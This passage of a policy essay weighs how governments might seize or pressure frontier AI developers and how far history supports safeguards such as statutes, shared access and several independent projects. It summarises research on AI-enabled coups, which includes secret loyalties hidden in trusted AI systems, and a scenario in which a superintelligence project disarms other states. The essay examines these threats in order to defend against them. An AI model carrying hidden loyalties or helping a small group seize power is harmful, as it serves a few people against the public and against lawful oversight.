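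*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the risk that a small group uses AI to take power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace many of them. The group might openly make AI systems loyal to one leader, hide a secret loyalty in systems that others trust, or keep the most capable models to itself. The paper proposes a safeguard against each threat: military AI should obey the law instead of a person and refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors should search for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions should share access to the best models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say before the executive introduces important AI systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

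These safeguards would be hard to add after a takeover. A president who had seized a developer for refusing orders would not want its models to refuse them. Congress would have more influence beforehand, when it could make the safeguards a condition of funding or authorizing a takeover.

### One Western project or several?

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their frontier developers into one government-led project. The best argument for this is that a project far ahead of its rivals could stop to fix a safety problem without losing its lead, which a developer with competitors close behind could not do. A single project would also have fewer sites to guard, and its officials could negotiate with China without first getting several companies to agree.

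The best argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm other states. This is speculative, but if it is even partly right, there would need to be very strong checks on whoever ran the project. The Manhattan Project had few checks. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Truman did not learn the details until he became president. With a single project, researchers who objected to an order would also have no competing developer to join, and officials would have no independent model to compare with their own.

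The case against merging the developers into one project is stronger at present. A law could make several developers slow down together, as Amodei's waiting period would, but no rule inside a monopoly fully replaces an independent competitor. Neither arrangement ends the race with China, and a merged Western project might look more threatening to Beijing than several companies do. The balance would change if AI became so dangerous that governments could not supervise even five developers.

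### Does the power to refuse invite coercion?

The main objection to protecting a developer's independence is that a company able to refuse the state gives the state a reason to take it over. The treatment of Anthropic, S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward supports this, and a federal appeals court has accepted that a developer's influence over its own models is a security risk.

But many refusals did not lead to seizure. Physicists refused and kept Los Alamos civilian. Anthropic also refused and was not seized, and the Pentagon could replace its models with OpenAI's. OpenAI complied and still faced official pressure.

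Refusing a state's demands seems most dangerous for a developer when the state already depends on its product, has no other supplier and learns of the objection late. The developer can reduce the danger by stating its limits before it signs a contract and by helping the state switch suppliers, as Anthropic offered to do. It can do little if no other company has a comparable model. Agreeing to every demand would make seizure less likely, but mainly because the state would already have what it wanted, so it would not resolve concerns about how a government would use the models.

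### How well history supports each arrangement

| Arrangement, best supported first | Effect on the odds of a takeover | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed access and emergency procedures | Lowers them | Reserve air fleet; private arms makers | Untested where the company objects to the use |
| Statutes on who may block what | Lowers them for ownership, raises them for halts | Truman's defeat over steel | Truman ignored the available procedure; the 2026 directive used export law |
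| Safeguards inside a government project | Little effect; less damage afterwards | CRITIC; civilian control of atomic energy from 1946 | Congress barely supervised the Manhattan Project |
| Owners in many countries | Uncertain | Intelsat | Long seizures of foreign-owned firms; Yukos |
| Company structures | Little effect | Some protection against a minority stake | S. A. Woods |
| Relocation | Raises them if attempted | Yandex's emigrants | Nexperia; Manus |

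Statutes come second because they have also limited how long seizures last. The 1943 law set a 60-day deadline for returning plants, which gave owners a date to argue about in court and in Congress. None of the current AI proposals sets a similar deadline for returning a developer, although the government would give up little by accepting one before a crisis.
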